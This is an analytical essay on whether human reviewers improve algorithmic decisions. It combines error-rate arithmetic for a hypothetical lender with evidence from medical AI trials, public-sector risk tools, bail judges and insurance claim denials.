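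Reviewers may also expect more blame for disagreeing with a system than for following it. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had 2,000 American adults judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When the AI system had recommended standard care, participants held the doctor less liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce the doctor's perceived liability. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality if an AI system had detected it.

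Such reactions give a cautious reviewer a reason to accept the machine's decision. If a loan officer overrides a refusal and the borrower defaults, the lender can trace the loss to her, but if she upholds a wrong refusal, nobody may learn that the applicant would have repaid. Making her personally responsible for errors could therefore increase overreliance unless the lender also checks a sample of the refusals she upheld.

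### When reassurance does harm

A safeguard that reassures people without correcting errors can leave them worse off. A loan applicant who believes an officer considered her case has less reason to appeal a wrong refusal. If few people complain, a regulator has less reason to inspect the lender, and its managers have less reason to improve the model.

There is good evidence that weak safeguards can reassure people. An empty sentence about regulations made decisions seem fairer, and Sele and Chugunova's participants were more confident in predictions that were slightly less accurate. It is less certain that reassured people then fail to protect themselves. The fairness experiments asked participants for ratings but did not test whether they would appeal a wrong refusal. The Dutch police experiment comes closer, because people who got an explanation were more likely to follow the system's recommendation,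 which would harm them whenever it was wrong.

Defenders of these safeguards can reply that acceptance has value of its own. Henning and Langenbach cite a long line of research, much of it by the psychologist Tom Tyler, finding that people who consider a procedure fair are more willing to accept its decisions and comply with the law. They also note the argument that public authorities ought to use procedures the public considers fair, regardless of these effects. A tax office or welfare agency can't function well if people regard all its decisions as illegitimate, even the accurate ones.

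Respect is another reason to involve a person. When a loan officer listens to an applicant explain her missed payments, the lender treats her as someone it owes an answer. That has some value even if the lender still refuses the loan, so the number of refusals reversed is an incomplete measure of what such conversations achieve.

This defence holds only if the safeguard is what it appears to be. An officer who listens to applicants shows them respect even when refusing them, but one who approves 400 files a day unread does not, however respected the applicants feel. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants at least knew when the human usually relied on the algorithm, so they were not misled about the human's role when they accepted it. A lender that wants to cite its customers' approval should likewise tell them how long officers spend on a file and how often they change a recommendation.

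The lender could also test whether trust depends on the quality of its review. It could tell one group of volunteers about a hypothetical review that catches 60% of wrong refusals, and another group about one that catches 5%. If both groups trusted the review equally, their trust would not be evidence that the review worked.

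## Deciding whether a human reviewer will help

A lender can have its customers' trust and still make more mistakes with human reviewers than without them. When this will happen can be worked out with simple arithmetic.

Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the reviewers' catch rate and *f* their false override rate. The error rate after review is then:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first part covers the errors reviewers miss, and the second covers the new errors they make. Review reduces errors only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*, meaning reviewers correct more wrong recommendations than they change from right to wrong.

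The formula assumes two possible outcomes, such as granting or refusing a loan, so changing a wrong recommendation always makes it right. Poland's employment service had three categories of support, so an adviser who rejected a wrong category could still pick another wrong one. The formula also assumes all errors are equally serious.

### The lender's 10,000 applications

Suppose the lender's officers catch 40% of wrong recommendations and wrongly change 3% of correct ones (the figures are invented). The table shows how their reviews affect the results of three models of different quality.

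| Model's error rate | Errors without review | Errors corrected | New errors | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 270 | 870 |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 285 | 585 |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 297 | 357 |

With the 10% model, review removes 130 errors. With the 5% model, equally careful officers add 85 errors, because they have fewer errors to catch and more correct recommendations to change wrongly. With the 1% model, they more than triple the errors. To reduce errors there, they would have to wrongly change fewer than about one in 250 correct recommendations.

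For these officers, review stops helping once the model's error rate falls below about 7%. A given rate of mistaken overrides does more harm when the system is more accurate. A law that requires review of every case could therefore reduce errors when it passes but increase them a few years later if the system has improved.

Equivalently, when there are only two possible outcomes, review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. With the 10% model, 400 of the officers' 670 overrides are right. With the 5% model, only 200 of 485 are right, even though the officers leave 97% of correct recommendations alone.

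The catch rate and the false override rate will probably change when the model does. A better model may make only errors that are hard to spot, which lowers the catch rate. Officers who come to trust the model may override it less often, which lowers both rates. So the lender has to estimate both rates again for each model, using files for which it knows the right answer.

A model with a low average error rate can also have days when it makes many more errors. If a software fault corrupted the income field and raised the 1% model's error rate to 30%, the officers would cut the errors from 3,000 to 2,010 in every 10,000 cases. That is a good reason to have officers available, but a weaker reason to have them review every file all year, because a supervisor who monitors refusals could notice the jump and order a full review only then.

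### When one error costs more than another

Suppose the 5% model's 500 errors are 250 wrong refusals and 250 wrong approvals, and officers catch 40% of each. Suppose the officers are cautious, so 235 of their 285 mistaken overrides turn a correct approval into a refusal.

| | Without review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 250 | 385 |
| Wrong approvals | 250 | 200 |
| All errors | 500 | 585 |

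If a wrong refusal costs the lender €500 in lost profit and a wrong approval costs €5,000 in unpaid debt, review cuts its losses from €1,375,000 to €1,192,500. The 500 hours of review would cost €20,000 at €40 an hour, so the lender would save €162,500 overall despite making more errors. Ignoring the cost of labour, review saves money whenever a wrong approval costs more than 2.7 times as much as a wrong refusal.

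But the review also means that 135 more people who would have repaid don't get a loan. A regulator who considers a wrong refusal as serious as a default would reject a review that the lender has good reason to adopt. Anyone who does this calculation should therefore say whose losses they counted.

### Better than the system, or better than the person?

The formula compares review with the system working alone, but review can also be compared with the person working alone. In the earlier invented example, officers who adjusted the model's recommendations got 11% of decisions wrong, far better than officers working alone (20%) but slightly worse than the model alone (10%).

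The right baseline depends on whether the lender may legally automate its decisions. If it may, a reviewer is justified on accuracy only if reviewed decisions are more accurate than the system's own. If the law requires a person to decide, officers should be at least as accurate with the system's advice as without it. A vendor with a good model will probably prefer to quote the comparison with people alone, because that test is easier to pass.

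*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

The average effect depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. Where people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. For example, one team used the same experimental design for two tasks on which its AI was right 73% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy its answers. When classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time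 alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

Most of those systems predate today's generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative systems, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also allowed a comparison with the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

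The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work. Results also varied so much between experiments that neither average predicts what will happen at a particular lender. But the two analyses found the same pattern in almost entirely different studies, so it is unlikely to be limited to older systems.

### When doctors make a medical AI less accurate

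In two medical studies, doctors with access to an AI system did worse than the system did alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those who could not, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In *RareLens* (2026), a system for rare diseases successfully completed 21.3% of cases from start to finish, compared with 10.0% for doctors who used it and 0.8% for doctors without it.

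In both studies, doctors did not make full use of good advice. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested review more directly. The paper's system, built at Google, interviewed actors playing patients in 60 scenarios and drafted a diagnosis and treatment plan for each. An experienced doctor then edited the draft, and independent doctors rated the diagnoses before and after the edits.

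The edits made the system's diagnoses worse in 13 of the 60 scenarios and better in only 4, while edits to other clinicians' drafts tended to improve them. The formula predicts this difference because the system's drafts were better to begin with, so reviewers had fewer errors to correct and more chances to introduce new ones. Distrust of AI can't explain it, since the reviewers did not know who or what had written a draft. However, the arrangement was new to the doctors, and the researchers think the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

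Better design can help doctors work with AI. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of a version of GPT customised for collaboration, clinicians scored 9.9 percentage points higher than with conventional resources when they saw the AI's opinion first, and 6.8 points higher when they used it as a second opinion. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), however, the trial did not show that clinicians using the AI did better than the AI alone. An earlier trial, in which GPT-4 helped doctors choose treatments, did not show this either.

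Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, object that written cases favour language models. A doctor in a clinic can see how a patient walks and hear a tremor in their voice, but a system that works only from text can't. This is a serious objection to applying the trial results directly to hospitals. It also applies to loan officers who, unlike Sele and Chugunova's participants, can get information the model doesn't have.

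Toma and Yusupov also argue that people and machines make partly different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's. This is true, but it helps only if the person can tell which is right when the two disagree. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader makes care safer only if that reader doesn't fail on the same cases for the same reasons. If our lender's model and its officers both underrate applicants who change jobs often, review won't correct that error.

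### Reviewing only the uncertain cases

The lender can also apply the formula to part of its caseload. Suppose 1,500 of the 5% model's decisions are low-confidence and 300 of those are wrong, an error rate of 20%. The other 8,500 are high-confidence and 200 are wrong, or about 2.4%. The officers' break-even point was 7%, so they should review only the first group. They would correct 120 errors and make 36 new ones, cutting the total from 500 to 416 in 75 hours. Reviewing everything would take 500 hours and leave 585 errors.

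This example may be too favourable, because cases that are hard for the model can also be hard for people. If the officers wrongly changed 10% of the correct recommendations in the uncertain group, they would make as many errors as they corrected.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this kind of routing with American adults who judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true. In the routed design, the AI decided alone when that probability was below 33% or above 69%, and people decided the rest. In an August 2026 revision, the researchers used the participants' behaviour to estimate how the designs would perform with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search.

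| Who decides | Accuracy with GPT-4o | Estimated accuracy with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| A person, who sees the AI's probability for every statement | 72.3% | 83.0% |
| AI when confident, a person otherwise | 74.9% | 86.7% |

With GPT-4o, routing was the most accurate design and took less than half as much of people's time as having them decide every case. People helped when the AI's confidence was low. When it put the chance at 50%, they were right about 62% of the time. When its confidence was high, they gave too much weight to their own opinion and would have done better to follow the AI.

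Involving people helps less with the newer model. Routing would still send them 13.9% of the statements, but would raise accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points over the AI alone. Having people decide every statement would lower accuracy by more than three points. These estimates assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's. The participants were ordinary adults, so professional fact-checkers might improve accuracy more.

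Showing people the AI's probability for the statements routed to them also made almost no difference to accuracy, which was 74.7% without it. The *Third annual transplant AI symposium* report describes a study of 227 radiologists in which AI assistance did not improve average accuracy and uncertain AI recommendations made it worse. Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the research team, proposes letting AI read the cases it is confident about and showing its advice on the others only to clinicians who are unsure. A lender that routes uncertain files to officers could likewise try hiding the AI's score from them.

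Routing depends on the model's confidence being low when it is likely to be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o's probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements it rated at 70% were true. A lender's model could be just as confident about an applicant whose salary someone had mistyped, and her file would never reach an officer. The lender would need to check a random sample of confident decisions to find such errors. In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR would also apply to the confident refusals because nobody reviews them, so the lender would need one of the article's three exceptions.

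### Using disagreement to choose cases

Disagreement between a person and an AI can help identify doubtful cases, as can a model's confidence. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this with more than 41,000 existing human judgments from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. They compared the results with the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises a person who then decides.

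The usual arrangement worked poorly because people tended to keep their first answer. On average, the AI correctly contradicted them in 21% of cases, and they then adopted its answer only 34% of the time. It wrongly contradicted them in 13% of cases, and they then rejected its answer 80% of the time. By those averages, they wrongly rejected the AI's answer in about 14 cases in 100 and rightly rejected it in about 10, so more than half of their overrides were mistakes.

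Independent judgment with a tie-breaker was more accurate than the usual arrangement in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. But when the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. A lender for which a missed error is especially costly might reasonably prefer the usual arrangement.

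The procedure also takes more work. Between 22% and 49% of cases needed a tie-breaker, depending on the dataset. At three minutes a file, our lender would spend 110 to 245 hours on second opinions, on top of the 500 hours for first opinions.

### Dividing the work

People and systems can also handle different parts of the same case. The lender's model could calculate whether an applicant can afford the repayments, while an officer checks the recorded salary against a payslip and asks about the missed payment. The officer would then correct the file and let the model score it again. That way, the officer does something the model can't do and doesn't have to guess whether its score is right.

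The evidence for dividing work between people and AI is promising but limited. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned them separate subtasks in advance, and the average gain in those experiments was not statistically significant. In the 2026 analysis, combinations that divided the work did better against both baselines. But those experiments may have differed in other ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as a hypothesis to test.

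The best-tested example of dividing work with AI is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, a system scored each examination for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read every examination, and a second read only the high-risk ones, where another reading was most likely to matter.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to standard reading by two radiologists. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection and workload figures below come from an earlier analysis of the trial that Sánchez summarises.

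| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44.2% lower | – |

Screening in the AI group caught a larger share of cancers without more false alarms, and radiologists did far less reading. The cancers found between screenings matter most for safety, because many are aggressive and radiologists missed some of them. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The difference could easily be due to chance (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), though headlines reported it as a 12% reduction. The trial showed,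 as it was designed to, that the new method was not meaningfully worse.

MASAI compared the new method with radiologists working without AI, and the method passed that baseline. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, and it cannot separate the benefit of sending examinations to one or two readers from the benefit of marking suspicious areas. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography device in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. Researchers have not yet measured whether the method saves lives or leads to more treatment of cancers that would never have caused harm.

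Our lender could copy the arrangement by having one officer read most files and two read those with the highest risk of a wrong decision. The screening programme could check its results by following women for two years and counting the cancers it had missed. The lender would find its results harder to judge, because a lender rarely finds out whether someone it refused would have repaid.

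## How reviewers behave in courts, agencies and hospitals

Public agencies rarely publish how often a system is wrong, how often reviewers catch its errors, or how often they override it when it is right. They are more likely to publish how often staff override the system overall, which doesn't show whether review reduces errors. Better evidence comes from researchers who estimated what would have happened if staff had always followed the system.

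### Override rates in public agencies

Staff seldom changed the output of three European systems. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives early figures for a tool that sorted unemployed people into three categories of support. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports a Catalan official's estimate of how often staff agree with a tool that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprinted New York Times investigation, gives officials' figure for VioGén, which Spanish police use to judge whether a woman's partner or ex-partner will attack her again.

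| System | What the output affects | Share of outputs that staff changed |
|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling tool | Which job programmes a person can apply for | Just under 1% |
| RisCanvi | Prison leave, transfers and parole | 5% or less |
| VioGén | Police protection | About 5% |

To judge from a low override rate whether reviewers are missing errors, we also need to know how often the system is wrong. In the notation used for the lender, reviewers override *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f* of all cases. If every override were right, *f* would be zero and the catch rate would have its highest possible value, the override rate divided by *e*. Loan officers who override 1% of recommendations might therefore be catching every error if the model is wrong 1% of the time, but at most one error in thirty if it is wrong 30% of the time.

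RisCanvi is the only one of the three with published figures that allow a rough estimate of how often its ratings were wrong. According to a 2014 official report, it gave a medium or high rating to 77% of the prisoners who went on to reoffend, and a low rating to 57% of those who did not. An outside researcher calculated from the same data that 82% of the medium and high ratings went to people who did not reoffend. These figures imply that about 11% of the prisoners reoffended. Among 1,000 prisoners, the rating would not have matched the outcome for about 408, of whom 383 were rated medium or high but did not reoffend, and 25 were rated low but did. If staff had changed 50 of the 1,000 ratings, all correctly, they would have fixed about one in eight of these errors.

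That calculation is harsh on the staff. A medium rating is not a prediction that someone will reoffend, so many of the 383 ratings may have been reasonable. The Catalan authorities have also revised the tool since 2014. Psychologists, social workers and other staff interview the prisoners and enter the risk factors themselves, so the about a hundred "validators" who approve the results are partly agreeing with their colleagues. Still, a great deal depends on their approval. Euronews (2024) cites an audit that found RisCanvi directly affected the cases of some 7,713 people as of 2022.

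Staff at Polish job centres accepted about 99 in 100 results from a tool that profiled unemployed people, and there is good reason to think they should have overridden it more often. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the tool failed basic methodological standards. Its data on unemployed people were unreliable, and its designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions rather than to their analyses. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work. But staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned an override.

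The official rate may also miss some of what the Polish staff did. They had to match each person's answer about the main obstacle to finding work with one of 22 set options. An adviser who disliked the likely result could have picked a different option, and the computer would have recorded no override. AlgorithmWatch reports that some offices treated the computer's result as final, some used it as one part of a wider assessment, and some may have adjusted results to suit the unemployed person. Sztandar-Sztanderska's later study, *How Context Matters* (2025), argues that research on oversight has focused on the limits of human thinking and neglected such differences between offices. It attributes the Polish advisers' behaviour to policy, organisational and professional factors as well as to the technology.

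In a 2014 study cited by AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, officers kept the algorithm's automatic score in 95% of cases, although they could raise it by hand. Eticas' outside audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, also gives 95%, as did officials in 2024. All three figures may come from the same measurement.

About 8% of the women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk and 14% of those it rated at low risk later reported being harmed again. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women after an assessment. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women (56%) had a negligible or low score. Because the review covered only women who were killed, it can't show how often low scores were wrong. A high score also brings more protection, which may prevent the attack it predicted.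 To judge the officers, a researcher would need to know which low scores they had reason to raise. According to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, the interior ministry has rarely let academics use the data, and nobody has carried out an independent audit with inside access.

### What caseworkers' overrides are worth

Sweden's employment service provides better evidence because its booking system works much like an experiment. Newly unemployed people choose a time for an online meeting without knowing which caseworker they will get, so the caseworkers see similar mixes of people. An algorithm recommends either an independent job search or a support programme, and the caseworker decides. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) analysed 130,705 of these decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022.

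The service wanted to support the people least likely to find work without help. Nobody can directly observe whether a caseworker chose well, because nobody can see how the people who joined a programme would have done without it. But if two caseworkers leave the same share of people to search on their own, and more of the first caseworker's searchers find jobs, the first was better at identifying who could manage without support. Rambjer used this comparison to estimate what the algorithm would have achieved.

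Only 20% of the caseworkers did better than the algorithm. Among people left to look for work on their own, the share who found a job was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been if caseworkers had followed every recommendation. Overrides also reduced employment overall, so better choices of programme did not make up for the caseworkers' less accurate judgements of who needed help.

The algorithm outperformed most caseworkers, even though they had met the jobseekers and could correct the inputs and rerun the tool. It classified only 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification. It relied on jobseekers' unverified answers and facts about their postcodes. A manual check of the service's records found that a fifth to a quarter of the files mentioned a job or course missing from the training database. Human discretion may therefore not help even when the model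 is mediocre.

Poor judgement explains only part of the result. Caseworkers had to record a reason whenever they overrode a recommendation for job search assistance. When the reason was that the jobseeker had good prospects of finding work, the caseworkers' choices were better than random. Rambjer concludes that caseworkers also had other aims, perhaps including respect for the jobseeker's wishes, which the service told them to consider. If a study measures only employment, an override that served a legitimate aim can still count as an error.

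Staff can also make a system useless by ignoring it. Rambjer describes an earlier randomised pilot in which an employment service gave some caseworkers a tool for choosing programmes. The caseworkers followed its recommendations so rarely that the researchers found no significant difference in employment.

### Judges and risk scores

American judges often receive a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or miss a court date. Many depart from it freely, so the problem is often that judges override the score badly, not that they defer to it.

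Rambjer took her method from a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) of bail judges, who decide which defendants may go home before trial. Nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers compared judges who received similar cases to estimate how well each judge's overrides worked. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of them chose no better than at random. The other 10%, who did better than the algorithm, made more use of relevant information that it lacked and reacted less strongly to striking events.

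Some judges' discretion is therefore worth keeping, though the average doesn't show this. In principle, a court could let the algorithm decide every case except those assigned to the better judges. But it would first need years of records to identify those judges, and few legislatures would give judges different powers based on their scores.

Stevenson and Doleac studied the sentencing of people convicted of felonies in Virginia. After the state introduced risk scores, judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. They found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. This is partly explained by judges being lenient with young defendants. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, but it is also a traditional reason for mercy, because people blame the young less.

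A judge who is lenient with a high-risk nineteen-year-old may have done exactly what the law asks for just punishment, even though her decision is a mistake when judged as a prediction. This matters less for the bail study than for sentencing, since a bail judge's task is closer to pure prediction. But anyone who calls an override wrong has to say what the decision was for. If a legislature adopts a risk score without specifying that purpose, each judge has to decide it individually.

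In the best-known randomised trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai and colleagues (2023) gave a judge an algorithm's risk assessment in randomly chosen cases. Their preliminary results showed that this made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what the defendants did next. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) later measured how accurately the judge required cash bail. They counted it as a mistake to require bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, or not to require it from someone who would have misbehaved. The algorithm's recommendations did not improve the judge's accuracy, and replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made the decisions less accurate.

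The Dane County result and the bail study can both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. They concern different places and algorithms, and the Dane County result comes from one judge, who may have resembled the 10% who beat the algorithm elsewhere. The result doesn't show that judges in general outperform risk scores, but telling this judge to obey one would also be a mistake.

The trial also shared a weakness with most others in the field. The judge saw the assessment in only some cases, and seeing it in one might have affected how the judge thought about the next. Imai and colleagues tested for this and found no sign of it, though they acknowledged that the test might have been too weak. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that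 only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using a system. Virginia's judges followed their scores less over time, which suggests that the first few months may not be typical.

### How hotline workers resisted faulty scores

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examined 41 policies and concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies require. One counterexample comes from child protection.

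In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers take reports of suspected abuse and neglect and decide which to investigate. A tool gives them a score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. For a time, a technical fault made the tool calculate some of its inputs wrongly, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. This let De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compare the scores workers saw with the correct ones.

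The workers' decisions changed after the county introduced the tool, so they were paying attention to it. But they were less likely to follow a score when the fault had distorted it, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) report the same pattern in a later analysis and see it as evidence for keeping people involved. They also compare the racial and socioeconomic gaps in the workers' decisions with those in the scores.

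The workers had heard from the caller what the child was alleged to have suffered, while the score drew on administrative records and left out the allegation. They could also look up the family's history and see when a low score did not match a long record of serious reports. Kawakami and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed workers in the county and found that such knowledge of the case influenced how much they relied on the tool, as did their beliefs about its limits and pressure from the organisation.

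The "wrong" scores in this study were ones the computer had miscalculated. A correctly calculated score can still be a bad prediction about a child, and the study doesn't establish that workers would notice. Workers followed the miscalculated scores less often, but they didn't catch every one, and the result doesn't show that they caught most of them. For our lender, the study suggests that an officer who has spoken to an applicant has a fair chance of spotting a mistyped salary, but it gives no reason to expect her to notice that the model underrates people who change jobs often.

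Grimon and Mills have since run a randomised trial in child protection, giving some teams of workers access to an algorithm's scores and others no access. Fewer children went to hospital with injuries when the teams had the scores. Rambjer cites the trial as a case where people and an algorithm achieved better outcomes together. It is stronger evidence than the Allegheny fault that such tools can help workers protect children, because it measured harm to children and not just whether workers followed a score. But it is only one trial, and its teams discussed reports together, so the result may not apply to an officer working through a queue of loan files alone.

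### Doctors who get wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues ran the experiment in which wrong suggestions misled 27 radiologists, and Sánchez reports the results in detail. The radiologists assigned each mammogram to a standard category of suspicion. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience of the radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
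|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group missed more than half of the errors. Every group also got about one in five mammograms wrong when the suggestion was right. Under the lender's formula, these rates imply that the inexperienced radiologists would have misclassified about 38% of the 40 test mammograms and the very experienced about 29%. Radiologists who copied every suggestion would have misclassified 30%.

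These numbers should not be applied to hospitals. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but no real system was used. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. Both columns come from readings with a suggestion, so the gap between them combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists using a real system found more cancers without raising more false alarms.

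A system can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors in the set, which probably exaggerates the effect, but the readers made the same kind of omission error as Skitka's students.

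Training did not prevent the problem in another trial. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to receive a language model's suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases, while the others received unaltered suggestions. The doctors who saw the errors reasoned less accurately. Because every doctor had taken the course, we can't tell from this trial whether untrained doctors would have done even worse, but a hospital that uses such a course as its main safeguard is relying on something that failed to prevent these mistakes.

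Some of this has little to do with machines. In a further experiment, doctors received the same wrong advice from either an AI system or what they believed was a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. Replacing a hospital's AI with a confident colleague would not necessarily make second opinions more independent.

### Denials in about a second

In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna could sign off denials of claims in batches without opening the patients' files. A computer system compared each treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay, and passed the claim to a company doctor if the two did not match. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

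At that speed, 300,000 reviews take about 100 hours, compared with 15,000 hours at our lender's three minutes a file. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for routine, inexpensive tests and did not deny anyone care, because the patients had already had the treatment. Those patients could still be left with the bill. When planning one such set of denials, Cigna expected only about 5% of people to appeal.

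The system was a simple matching program, not what most people would call AI, and the review times don't show how many denials were wrong. Most may have been right if the list of diagnoses was sound. But a doctor who has not opened the file cannot tell when a patient has an unusual condition that justifies the test. Even a skilled doctor reviewing cases this way will catch almost none of the wrong denials, and the review would be weak evidence in court that a person really took part.

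These doctors' failure differs from that of the radiologists, who looked at their cases but were misled and would need help to form their own judgement. The Cigna doctors were trained to judge claims, but their process didn't require them to, so warning them about automation bias would have changed nothing.

### When review has a chance

Any list of conditions rests on comparing unlike cases, because nobody has randomly given some agencies enough time and authority for review and withheld them from others. The comparison is still useful, partly because it rules out some simple answers.

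A reviewer needs information that the system lacks or has wrong. Allegheny's hotline workers had such information, but Sele and Chugunova's students saw only the nine facts the model had. Extra information helps only if it bears on the outcome and the reviewer gives it the right weight, as the better bail judges seem to have done. Swedish caseworkers talked with each jobseeker and still mostly did worse than the algorithm. A payslip that contradicts the recorded salary is a good reason to override the system, but an officer's impression that an applicant sounded nervous probably isn't.

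It also helps if the reviewer can check the output easily. In a trial of 685 patients, a system that marked possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. The doctor only has to look at the marked spot, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis for a complicated illness requires redoing much of the reasoning. Sánchez suggests this difference may explain why AI support has worked better in screening than in open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested the idea.

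Time is the easiest condition to measure. Nobody can review a claim in one second, and Poland's advisers said they accepted results they might have questioned because they lacked time. More time does not guarantee better review, because an officer can spend most of it finding reasons to agree with the score.

Judges and loan officers get little feedback on the people they detain or refuse, and the feedback reviewers do get is often lopsided. A Spanish police officer will hear if a man kills a woman who had a low risk score, but not if a woman with a high score was never in danger. Reviewers who hear only about missed dangers may come to override the tool in only one direction.

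People who use a bad system may not notice its faults, even with frequent feedback. Hundreds of American hospitals installed a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had worked with it daily, but they saw its alerts one patient at a time. Reviewers can't see the pattern themselves, so their organisation has to collect the results and show them.

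Reviewers may also get worse at the task they are supposed to check. At four Polish centres, experienced doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres adopted an AI aid and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods, so a change in patients or season could explain some of the fall. If the loss is real, organisations that rely on staff to take over when the system fails should have them do some cases without it.

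Reviewers may lack the power to change an algorithm's decisions, or may be afraid to use it. When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The EDPS also notes that people who have the power may not use it because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right. Poland's advisers had a similar fear.

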